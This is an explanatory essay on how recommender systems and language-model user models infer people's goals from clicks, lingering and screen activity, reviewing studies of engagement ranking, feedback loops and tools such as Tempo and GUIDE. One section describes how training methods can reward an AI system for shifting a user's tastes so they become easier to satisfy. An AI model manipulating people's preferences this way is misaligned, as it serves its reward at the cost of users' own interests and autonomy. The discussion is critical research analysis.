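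A developer could check for learning by tracking whether a person's choices change over several weeks. If she returns to certain subjects more often and samples new ones less, a learning model is more plausible. If her browsing is as scattered in the tenth week as in the first, the model probably doesn't fit, and a system that used it would keep treating her preferences as still forming. The feed has to offer a steady variety of items during this test. Otherwise, her choices may narrow only because the recommendations did.

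When someone explores to learn, returning to a familiar subject is better evidence of liking than opening a new one, because she has less left to find out. The woman with the feed had already looked at one photo of a tiled kitchen for 9 seconds before she opened the second. Curiosity about her own tastes is therefore a slightly weaker explanation for that click than for her click on the answer about lime plaster.

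## Do people value what holds their attention?

People often spend time on things they later wish they had skipped. If the woman with the feed asked the next morning for more about pensions and less celebrity gossip, a system that could predict her every click would still have to choose whether to follow her clicks or her request.

Several social networks use algorithms that rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent. Researchers have compared what holds people's attention on these networks with what they value, and the results are mixed. For example, Twitter users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to a plain list of recent posts, but they liked its political posts less.

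### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares browsing to eating potato chips at a party. A guest who has nearly emptied the bowl may want more, or may hope the host takes the bowl away. In the paper's model, a person has an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a reflective self that thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the feed at all.

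A session works as follows:

1. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self, until she has had enough. After each item, the probability that she still wants more is q.
2. Each item takes time that she could have spent on something else, which would have been worth W.
3. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness".
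4. If the impulsive self isn't drawn in, the reflective self decides whether to leave.

On average, she looks at 1 / (1 − q) items while she is still getting something out of them, and another p / (1 − p) after she has had enough. This gives

average session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p · W / (1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't visit. The table shows examples with invented numbers, where v is 1.5 and W is 1.

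| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More satisfying | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Most moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | None | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen sessions from 10 items to 14, but one makes her better off and the other much worse off. A company that measured only session length couldn't tell them apart. If it kept increasing the feed's moreishness, sessions would grow until she suddenly stopped visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness changes, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves her with no net benefit. They suggest this is why some of a platform's heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

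Moreishness isn't always harmful, because content that draws in the impulsive self may also be better. Suppose v rises with p as v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Her net benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero when p is about 0.9, where sessions are longest, at nearly 19 items.

The company in this model wants to make people happy, so the harm comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from chasing profit. The model assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the person's real ones, and that she correctly predicts how a visit will go. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay might keep returning to a feed that leaves her worse off, so even regular visits would be weak evidence that she benefits.

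### Predicting behaviour without understanding it

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) describes an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. It reliably restocks the milk. But the owner can't resist Doritos and so used to buy only small bags, which the pantry gradually replaces with large ones because it has learned what the owner will eat rather than what the owner wants to eat.

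They call this an inversion problem because the system has to work backwards from behaviour to a state of mind. They compare it to sonar, where a crew can measure how long a sound takes to return but needs to know how fast sound travels in water to turn that time into a distance. Recording more echoes wouldn't replace this knowledge. Reward learning depends on its observation model in the same way, and more clicks can't make up for a wrong one.

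Their evidence includes an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which found that the main feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower for Black and white users in the United States, and posts from Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how interested people were in the posts. People said they valued posts from both groups of friends equally. The researchers found no such bias in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people consider more carefully. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

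This suggests that quick, automatic behaviour is a worse guide to what people endorse than deliberate choices are. The two Facebook algorithms differ in other ways, so comparing them is weak evidence by itself, but the time-pressure experiment supports the same explanation. Scrolling past a post is among the quickest and most automatic browsing behaviours.

### Twitter's ranking and a plain timeline

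In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then saw their tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

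In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets based on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Two minutes is far longer than a pause while scrolling, so the study is better evidence about active reactions and long reading than about brief looks.

The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

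| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking also selected more partisan tweets and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 in each case. Readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards. They also felt more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make people happier but less angry, since platforms test their rankings partly on whether people come back.

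Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. When asked, however, people favoured it only slightly overall and went against it on politics. This is fairly good evidence that what engages people differs from what they endorse. It doesn't show that people disliked the ranked feed, and replacing it with a list of recent tweets would probably make the feed slightly worse for many of them.

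The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated about twenty tweets each, many of which someone scrolling normally would have ignored.

### Angry replies on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds on X (formerly Twitter) with people's general values. In September and October 2024, 715 US users completed a survey based on a version of Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values with 19 values, including humility and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from the "Following" feed, which shows accounts the person has chosen, and the "For You" feed, which an algorithm selects. The researchers then scored the posts for the same 19 values.

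According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values than posts that matched them. The algorithm used follows, reposts and reading time, and weighted replies especially heavily.

Replies seem to explain much of the mismatch. People mostly liked posts that fitted their values, but often replied to posts that didn't. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the research team's own account in Fast Company Middle East, concludes that the algorithm still learned far more from replies than from likes. Someone who argued with an infuriating post would therefore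 see more posts like it.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported this explanation, telling users that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts a fifteenfold boost, which Bier said had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. The study may therefore no longer describe how X works.

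The study was observational, so its results could have another explanation. The algorithm most often promoted posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most often demoted posts about caring for people and protecting nature. If it did this for everyone, people who cared most about nature would see more posts that clashed with their values, whatever they replied to. This could also help explain why the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The research team attributes the difference to Democrats objecting more strongly to the posts they reply to, but Epstein told 404 Media that X may just contain more right-wing content.

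A reply takes effort, so it is good evidence that a post matters to someone, but it doesn't show whether she wants more posts like it. Lingering has the same weakness and is much less deliberate. A system could reduce the problem for replies by reading them, since "this is nonsense" is easy to distinguish from "thank you", but lingering leaves no text to read.

### Changing the feed on Bluesky

Both studies compared feeds without changing what people normally saw. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment that did change it. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election:

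- an engagement-based feed, meant to resemble those of X and Meta
- a chronological feed, with the newest posts first
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which gave less prominence to people who post very often and made toxic posts less likely to appear.

Northwestern University describes the first feed's ranking only as predicted engagement, so the experiment can't separate the effects of likes, replies and lingering. This feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. People who used it also came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts.

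After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. But the engagement-based feed had no significant effect on how much people posted, liked or shared. A company that judged the feeds by those behaviours would have had little reason to think people enjoyed one more than another.

The diversified feed changed several things at once, so it is unclear which of them people appreciated. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports that the feed mainly reduced the prominence of accounts that engagement-based ranking usually promotes, and didn't deliberately include a range of political views. The results also may not generalize, because Bluesky's users lean left and the eight weeks studied were around an election.

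### Do people linger on what upsets them?

None of these three studies timed how long people looked at upsetting posts. Twitter's ranking favoured angry tweets, which suggests that people engaged with them more, but the ranking combined ten behaviours, so the extra engagement could have come from replies rather than from longer viewing. It is therefore plausible that people linger on upsetting material against their own wishes, but the evidence is indirect.

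Kleinberg and Mullainathan offer a psychological reason why people may not value what holds their attention. People choose differently in a "hot" emotional state than in a "cool" one, and emotionally charged posts can put them in a hot state. They also cite randomised experiments in which people who stopped using social media became happier. Those experiments removed pleasant posts as well as upsetting ones, so they can't isolate the effect of lingering on the upsetting ones.

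People sometimes pay attention to unwelcome material deliberately. A woman whose mother has just had a frightening diagnosis may read about the disease for an hour, hate it, and still want an assistant to find her more. Someone else may reply to a false claim because she thinks people ought to challenge false claims. Epstein and colleagues describe the Democrats in their study as "confronting" posts that clash with their values. Some of them may value doing this, even though they don't want to read the posts.

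A developer could at least use a separate observation model for upsetting material. Someone might look longer at ordinary posts when she wants more of them, but look at upsetting posts for the same time whether or not she wants more. A long look at an upsetting post would then be no evidence of whether she wants more, and the system would have to use something else, such as whether she searched for the subject herself.

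### Are stated preferences more reliable?

Milli and colleagues also tested a feed based on people's answers. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten that the person most wanted. This selection contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side than Twitter's selection did, but about as much towards the other side.

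Choosing tweets by people's answers therefore produced a calmer feed, but also one that agreed with them more. The greater agreement may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. If the pool had included more polite tweets from their opponents, people might have welcomed them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents, the selection was much less hostile and didn't increase people's exposure to their own side.

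The Facebook audit found the opposite for race and religion, where people's answers were less biased than the ranking. Milli and colleagues suggest that people favour their own race or religion more automatically than their own political side, which they favour partly on purpose. If so, reflection removes only the biases people don't endorse.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) surveyed young adults for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted such content in their ideal feed. Those in the final sample gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but didn't engage with them significantly more.

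Twenty of these people, aged 19 to 24, then designed a news feed from 15 posts for an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources near the top than a feed ranked by the posts' original engagement did. Their feeds also resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, so the designers tended to avoid popular posts. The designed feeds included about as many views from both sides as the engagement feed, unlike the selections based on Twitter users' answers.

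The study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded people without one. They also defined it generously. Someone had a gap if she engaged with low-quality news after giving that kind of content one coin or less, but splitting ten coins evenly among eight posts gives each only 1.25. In the design task, people making a feed for someone else may choose what they think a person ought to read, and might soon tire of it themselves. Kim and colleagues chose this task to discourage self-flattering answers, but it measures people's ideals for feeds in general more than their own wishes.

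In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rank feeds by Schwartz's values instead of asking people about individual posts. This requires far fewer questions, but a feed that matched someone's values perfectly might never challenge them. Epstein, who worked on the X study with Jahanbakhsh, told 404 Media that such "value echo chambers" would be frightening.

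A person's reflective answer can also go further than she really wants. If the woman with the feed says she wants to read about pensions, an assistant that removes all the gossip might make her evenings miserable. The owner of the smart pantry had a similar problem and solved it with small bags of Doritos instead of giving them up.

### When a feed shapes its own data

A feed that learns from clicks influences which clicks it gets next. Earlier sections described one effect, the loss of data about items that a good ranker places too low for people to see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2025) models another, in which the most active users determine what everyone else sees.

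In their model, people arrive one at a time and click on one of N news items. The probability that a person clicks on item n is proportional to

β^(N − rank of n) × C(stance of n, stance of the person)

Here β measures position bias, and C measures how much people with a given political stance favour items with another. After each click, the system updates the ranking:

1. The item's popularity rises by 1, or by 1 + η if the person also likes or shares it.
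2. The rise counts in full for people in the same broad political group (left, centre or right). For everyone else, the system multiplies it by 1 − λ, so a λ of 1 gives each group its own ranking.
3. The system sorts the items by popularity for the next person.

To estimate β and C, the researchers showed 432 people ten news items on each of four topics, including immigration and vaccination, in random order. They estimated β at 1.09, which makes the top item about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as an equally appealing item in tenth place. People with extreme views said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30 to 40% for everyone else.

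This difference matters when the system rewards likes and shares. If η is 100, a click from someone who likes or shares half of what she opens adds 51 points of popularity on average, compared with 36 for someone who does so 35% of the time. Each click from the first person therefore has about 1.4 times as much influence on the ranking.

The researchers then tested the model with 1,534 people, using rankings that changed after each visit. Some rankings used only clicks and were the same for everyone (η = 0, λ = 0). Others rewarded likes and shares heavily and were separate for the left and right (η = 100, λ = 1). With the second kind, people on both sides clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15 to 20% less often on centrist ones. Centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 in the shared rankings, 3.9 in the left's and 5.5 in the right's.

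The model keeps C constant, yet its simulations closely matched the experiment's results. People's clicks can therefore become more extreme without their tastes changing. A system that ignored the ranking's effect would wrongly infer that they had come to prefer extreme articles.

The experiment changed both settings together, so only the simulations can separate their effects. They suggest that personalisation does more to divide the two sides. The experiment also required people to click on something, whereas a reader at home could close the page. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and adds survey evidence from Italy and the United States, which suggests that a 2018 Facebook update giving more weight to certain kinds of engagement contributed to ideological extremism.

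### When a feed changes what people want

Feeds may also change the people who use them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that the study involved nearly 5,000 people and that the effects persisted after they returned to a chronological feed.

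Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects, so this may depend on the platform. It could also depend on whether the algorithm is being turned on or off. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. If they still follow those accounts after leaving the algorithmic feed, their chronological feed will contain some of what the algorithm chose, so turning the algorithm off wouldn't undo its effects.

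*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) distinguishes two effects that people often confuse: a "filter bubble", in which a system shows a person a limited selection, and an "echo chamber", in which repeated exposure strengthens or weakens the person's interest. The loop in D'Ignazi and colleagues' model needs only a filter bubble. If both effects are present, a small early interest could grow until it crowded out the rest. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes a 2021 model where this happens. Recommended articles made a simulated reader's opinions more extreme, which in turn led to more engagement.

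People may resist recommendations that shift their opinions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who notice their opinions drifting and cut back on recommended content. It assumes that their opinions then return to a personal baseline, as people's moods often do after good or bad news. The lasting effects on X suggest that political opinions don't always return that quickly.

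If a system can change what someone wants, its developer has to decide which of that person's wants it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions, which specifies the possible situations, the available actions, how likely each action is to lead to each situation, and the reward for each step. The paper replaces the single reward with a set of rewards, R_θ, where θ is what the person currently wants. The system's actions can change θ, and the same event can be good under one θ and bad under another.

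Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evening of kitchen articles is now worth 3 to the woman with the feed and an evening of gossip is worth 1. After 30 evenings of gossip, her tastes would change so that gossip was worth 5 and kitchen articles 1. The table shows the total value of two plans for the next 90 evenings.

| Tastes used to judge the plans | Kitchens every evening | Gossip every evening |
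|---|---|---|
| Her tastes now | 270 | 90 |
| Her tastes on each evening | 270 | 330 |
| The tastes that gossip would give her | 90 | 450 |

A system that maximised her total satisfaction across the evenings would choose gossip, because the extra enjoyment later outweighs the 30 dull evenings at the start. It would have made her tastes easier to satisfy, without anyone intending this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows that existing methods for training AI systems to follow people's preferences can reward this kind of influence. In her case, the incentive appears only if the system plans more than 60 evenings ahead, since kitchens would satisfy her more over a shorter period.

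Using only her present tastes would remove this incentive, but it would also stop the system from helping her acquire tastes she might be glad to have. She might find the first few articles about pensions tedious and later be pleased she had read them. More browsing data could improve the estimates in each row of the table, but it couldn't show which row the system should use.

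## How well do current AI systems infer goals by watching people?

A recommender usually turns behaviour into a score for each item, while a language model can turn the same behaviour into written statements about the person. After the woman's evening with the feed, a recommender might raise its scores for photos of tiled kitchens. A language model could write that she is probably planning to redo her kitchen, and list the photos and the answer about lime plaster as evidence. The statement is more useful to an assistant, which can use it to offer kinds of help that the feed never contained, such as comparing tilers' prices.

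Language models also supply the observation model. They have learned from text why people tend to do things, so developers no longer have to estimate how much more likely a long look is when someone has a goal, and the models can interpret behaviour that no developer planned for. But their assumptions are harder to check than a formula's, because nobody can look up the probability a language model gives to a long look at something useless.

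### How General User Models work

Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that learns about a person from whatever appears on her screen. It keeps a list of statements about her, each with a level of confidence, and updates the list as follows:

1. **Observe.** The system takes screenshots as she types and clicks, and a model that can read images describes what she saw and did.
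2. **Audit.** A language model judges whether she would expect the system to record this, and blocks it if not.
3. **Propose.** The language model explains what the behaviour might mean, then writes statements about her. It gives each one a confidence from 1 to 10 and a rate at which it goes out of date.
4. **Retrieve.** The system searches for older statements on the same subject, favouring recent ones.
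5. **Revise.** The language model rewrites the related statements in light of the new evidence and raises or lowers their confidence.

In one example, the system recorded that a researcher looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and then that he had sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting, each with a confidence of 6. It merged these into a statement that ice cream recipes regularly distract him, with a confidence of 10. That is a big jump for two observations. The language model writes the number directly, without a calculation like Bayes' rule.

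In the first test, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails, and each judged ten of its statements. They rated 76% as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. Two simpler versions, which couldn't search for older statements, scored 73% and 74%, so retrieval made no significant difference to accuracy. But when people ranked the versions' statements against each other, they preferred the full system's.

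Shaikh and colleagues also used the Brier score to measure whether the system's confidence levels were realistic. This score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the truth, which counts as 1 for an accurate statement and 0 for an inaccurate one. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The full system scored 0.17. Giving every statement the overall accuracy rate, 76%, as its confidence would have scored 0.18. The system's confidence levels were therefore only slightly more useful than that one number, mainly because they were too low.

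A second test used screenshots from five people over five days. The participants rated 79% of the statements as accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as well calibrated too, although giving every statement a confidence of 50% would have scored better, at 0.25.

The second test included an assistant, Gumbo, that used the statements to offer help. One participant watched live streams of video games. Gumbo inferred which game characters interested him from where he paused, how long he paused and what he replayed, then suggested other streamers who played those characters. He later watched some of those streamers. This is only one case of lingering revealing what someone wanted. Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions as strong or excellent. They also complained that it suggested things they had already finished.

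### From what people do to why they do it

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2026) argue that statements like these mostly describe what people do, which leaves the inversion problem unsolved. Their method tries to infer motives in layers. A language model first turns screenshots into observations. It then looks for observations from the same day that repeat or conflict, and writes a motive that would explain them. Finally, it repeats this step with the motives from different days.

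The same behavior can fit several motives. If someone is handling many administrative tasks and volunteers for more, the model might infer that she takes on too much. If she is handling the same tasks while important work sits unfinished, it might infer that she is putting that work off.

Nine people let the behavior latticing system record their screens for at least four days, then rated its statements and those of a General User Model from −3 to 3. The two systems produced quite different statements about the same person. The General User Model noted that one man used a particular timer website when he worked. Behavior latticing inferred that his use of productivity tools showed an intention to work, but that he often turned to them only after tasks had piled up.

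| Rating | Behavior latticing | General User Model |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals who I am, not just what I do | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Is accurate | 1.30 | 1.72 |

The difference in depth is large and statistically clear. But a study of nine people is too small to support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the method adds this depth without sacrificing accuracy. The difference in accuracy is not significant (p = 0.08), but a rough calculation from their test puts the loss anywhere between zero and about 0.9 points. It would also be surprising if guesses about motives were as reliable as descriptions of behaviour.

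Some mistakes came from the system judging people's lives. It told one man that cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed about the tension but not that it was a problem. Other mistakes came from the short recording period. The system watched one woman only during her spring break, and she felt its statements described who she was that week.

The researchers then tested an agent called Dawn, which uses the inferred motives to decide how to help. Twelve other people rated 140 proposed actions for 35 of their own tasks from 1 to 7. Half of the actions came from Dawn, and half from an agent given the task details but not the motives. For a woman writing a report, the second agent offered to draft an outline. Dawn had inferred that she turned to social media when work felt uncertain, so it offered to split the report into small steps with planned breaks.

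People rated Dawn's actions higher than the comparison agent's for addressing their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84), and rated the two equally for immediate usefulness (4.87). This suggests that inferring motives can lead to better help. But the comparison agent had no General User Model, so the test can't show that guesses about motives are more useful than plainer statements about a person.

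### Building up to life goals

Sapkota, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, aim higher still. Their system, Tempo, arranges behaviour in four levels:

- Operations are single events, such as opening an encyclopaedia page about a footballer.
- Actions group operations that share an immediate purpose, such as following up on a chat about football.
- Activities are patterns of actions with a common motive, often spread over several days.
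- Strivings are long-term pursuits that a person keeps returning to, such as staying close to family abroad.

The upper levels involve a lot of interpretation. On the first author's computer, Tempo recorded concert videos, food orders, research into health monitoring and messages about election news. It grouped them as a way of managing homesickness, then inferred a striving to preserve cultural identity and family ties. Someone who had never left home might also watch concerts and order food, so those activities alone are weak evidence of homesickness.

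Before recording starts, people answer twelve questions about topics such as their roles, routines, sources of stress and recent changes, but they aren't asked for their goals. In the study, 14 people used Tempo for a week and rated the strivings it inferred. Their average accuracy rating was 1.25 on a scale from −3 to 3. They also rated strivings from two reduced versions of Tempo, without knowing which version had produced which.

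| Version | Strivings per person | Strivings rated 1 or higher for accuracy | Whole list reflects what matters to me (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tempo | 4.9 | 80% | 0.57 |
| Without the self-description | 6.1 | 79% | 0.79 |
| Without the self-description or the levels | 6.6 | 79% | 0.07 |

Neither the levels nor the self-description made the strivings noticeably more accurate. The levels helped produce a list that represented the person better. The self-description improved the ratings of individual strivings, mostly on whether they reflected the person's priorities. The share of positive ratings on that measure rose from 73% to 87%. Part of this gain may come from the system repeating people's own answers back to them. The self-description could also mislead the system. One participant had to point out that she was not pivoting to a career in software engineering.

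People could also correct Tempo by rewording, merging, moving or removing its inferences, and it treated their corrections as fixed from then on. For example, it had interpreted the first author's messages about research paperwork as an effort to build a professional reputation. When he removed that activity, the system moved the messages to a research activity and merged two strivings into one. Participants found editing much easier to follow when they could see the levels. With the levels, 93% said they could see how Tempo had reached its inferences, compared with 43% when they saw only strivings and screenshots. But each person had only one editing session, so the study doesn't show whether corrections improve later inferences.

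### Why more data may not settle the goal

Sapkota and colleagues give the example of a person researching a city they have never visited, updating a spreadsheet to see if they can afford the move, and texting their partner about schools. The person could be trying to build a stable home for a growing family, or to leave a place where they no longer feel they belong. Both goals lead to much the same searches, so another month of screenshots might not reveal which one the person has.

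More data would help if the two goals eventually led to different behaviour, or if the person told a friend why they wanted to move. But people don't always write their reasons down, and Tempo's participants said that relationships, health and other parts of life away from the computer were central to their goals.

The person may not know their own goal either. One participant could tell that a striving was wrong but said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted the system to suggest alternatives. Such uncertainty is probably common in open-ended exploration.

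### Can people judge statements about themselves?

All these accuracy figures rely on people judging statements about themselves, which is easy to get wrong. In the Barnum effect, for example, people believe that vague personality descriptions fit them especially well. Sapkota and colleagues found that several participants accepted Tempo's strivings without checking the evidence because the system had told them something validating. Participants in both of the later studies compared the system to a therapist. This shows that they found the statements convincing, but people can also find a wrong guess convincing if it flatters them.

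Mixing in statements written about other participants could measure people's general tendency to agree. If people rated those statements as accurate 60% of the time, an accuracy of 80% would be much less impressive. In these studies, people rated only statements about themselves. Comparisons between versions are less affected, since the tendency to agree would raise every version's score. But it could still favour a system that writes in a more personal style, which may explain part of behavior latticing's lead on depth.

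People also behaved differently because the system was watching. One of Tempo's participants worked harder than usual, another resisted distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp. A system that infers goals from such a week may describe the person a participant would like to be. This description could be closer to the participant's endorsed values, but it would be a poor guide to how they normally browse.

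The samples are also small and unusual. The five people in the screenshot test of General User Models knew the researchers or knew someone who did. Sapkota and colleagues say their participants were comfortable with AI and spent much of each day at a computer. As a result, Tempo's strivings leaned towards work.

Above all, work screens contain a lot of text that states goals outright. A General User Model can infer with certainty from a wedding invitation on the screen that the person has been invited to a wedding. The accuracy figures combine inferences like this with inferences about what someone's pauses and detours mean, so they are weak evidence of how well the same systems would infer goals from the woman's feed, where she typed nothing.

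### A test against what people said at the time

*GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead based its correct answers on what users said as they worked. The researchers recorded 54 novices thinking aloud in 120 sessions with programs such as Photoshop and Excel. A language model used these comments to label what each person was doing, what they were trying to do and whether they needed help, and people checked the labels. The researchers then gave eight AI models 32 frames from each clip, without the sound, and asked them to identify the same three things.

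| Question | Simple guess | Best model | Best model with extra context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of nine states is the person in, such as exploring or frustrated? | 11% | 44.6% | 45.6% |
| Which of four things are they trying to do? | 25% | 71.4% | 72.6% |
| Do they need help? | 66% | 69.8% | 87.9% |
| Which of four kinds of help do they need? | 25% | 55.0% | 82.8% |

People needed help in 66% of the clips, so always answering "yes" to the third question would be right 66% of the time. The best model did only slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did best on the other three questions, identified only 9% of the moments when people needed help. Models often mislabeled frustration as confident work or deliberate exploration. Someone who keeps undoing a change might be stuck or might be trying out options, and the screen looks similar in both cases.

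The last column shows how much the models improved when they were given extra information. This was the person's previous state for the first question, their current state for the second, and both their state and their intention for the two questions about help. The large gains on the help questions suggest that the models mostly had trouble understanding the person, rather than thinking of suitable help. But the intentions came from the same comments as the correct answers, so they may have given some answers away.

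Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was among the newest models tested. Current models are much stronger and would probably score higher. GUIDE also tests whether models can infer immediate intentions, such as adding a progress bar, during tasks the researchers set. These should be easier to infer than the reason someone is looking at kitchens.

### Written profiles from ordinary logs

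Logs from entertainment and shopping services are closer to open-ended exploration than recordings of office work are. *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Sabouri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of describing 10,000 users of a streaming service. For the simpler profile, the system converts the description of each title a person watched into a list of numbers and averages the lists. For the written profile, a language model summarises the person's tastes in words, and the system converts the summary into numbers in the same way. The rest of the recommender has the same design for both.

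The researchers then checked how many of the titles each person later watched were in the system's top ten recommendations. People counted as explorers if they watched nothing in the test period that they had already watched in the earlier training period. The table compares the written profile with the average.

| Viewers | Share of users | Later viewing found in the top ten | Same, with more credit for higher places |
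|---|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 18% | +18.7% | +31.5% |
| Everyone else | 82% | −31.7% | −27.8% |
| All | 100% | −30.7% | −26.9% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 18.7%. A written summary loses detail about particular titles, which matters for people who return to them. But it may keep broader themes that carry over to new titles, which could help infer what an exploring person might like next.

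But the gain among explorers may come partly from recommending popular titles rather than from inferring their tastes better. Written profiles led the system to recommend more popular titles and to use about 80% less of the catalogue, and popular titles are a safe guess for someone who is about to watch something new. The service also published only relative changes, so the 31.5% gain could be tiny in absolute terms if the system rarely predicted explorers' choices to begin with.

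The study labelled viewers as explorers by what they watched later, so a developer who wanted to use written profiles only for explorers would need another way to identify them in advance. Written profiles also cost much more to produce. In a companion paper, *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026), the same researchers recommend the simple average as the default.

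Pinterest uses a language model to name what its users are trying to do. FORSMILE's *Pinterestの「目的推定」AI* (2026), a Japanese article about an October 2026 post by Pinterest's engineers, reports that the company distinguishes interests, such as summer clothes, from "journeys", such as deciding what to wear to a wedding in August. A person may have several journeys at once, such as renovating a kitchen and growing vegetables, and each can last for weeks or months.

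The model reads up to 150 of a person's actions from the past year and writes up to about a dozen short names, such as "modern farmhouse kitchen". Pinterest trained it to imitate a much larger model that would have cost too much to run for hundreds of millions of people. An older system, which grouped similar keywords, sometimes split one kitchen renovation into separate journeys for cabinets, worktops and tiles. A few clicks on celebrities or joke images could also push everything else off the top of its list.

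The actions are searches, saves, likes, clicks, comments and hides. Searches and saves count the most, and hides count as evidence against a journey. The list leaves out viewing time and passive skips, so the best-known attempt to infer projects from browsing at this scale makes little use of what people linger on. The model is also instructed to ignore one-off actions and return an empty list if the log doesn't support any journey.

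Pinterest uses the names to choose what to send in emails and notifications. The new system raised email clicks by 1.1% and notification opens by 1.3% over the older one in the United States and Canada. The older system had raised email clicks by 88% over notifications based on interests alone, which suggests that projects are much more useful than interests here. But FORSMILE reports that Pinterest gave no figure for how many of the journeys were right, and people may click on an email about kitchens without planning one.

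### When a system acts on a guess

Consumer agents can now send email and buy things unprompted, so a wrong inference can cost a person money or embarrass her. The required confidence should depend on what the system is about to do. Gumbo used a rule for this that weighs three quantities: the benefit B of wanted help, the cost F of unwanted help, and the cost M of staying silent when the person wanted help. If p is the probability that she wants the help, offering it is better than staying silent when

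p · B − (1 − p) · F > −p · M

which simplifies to

p > F / (B + F + M)

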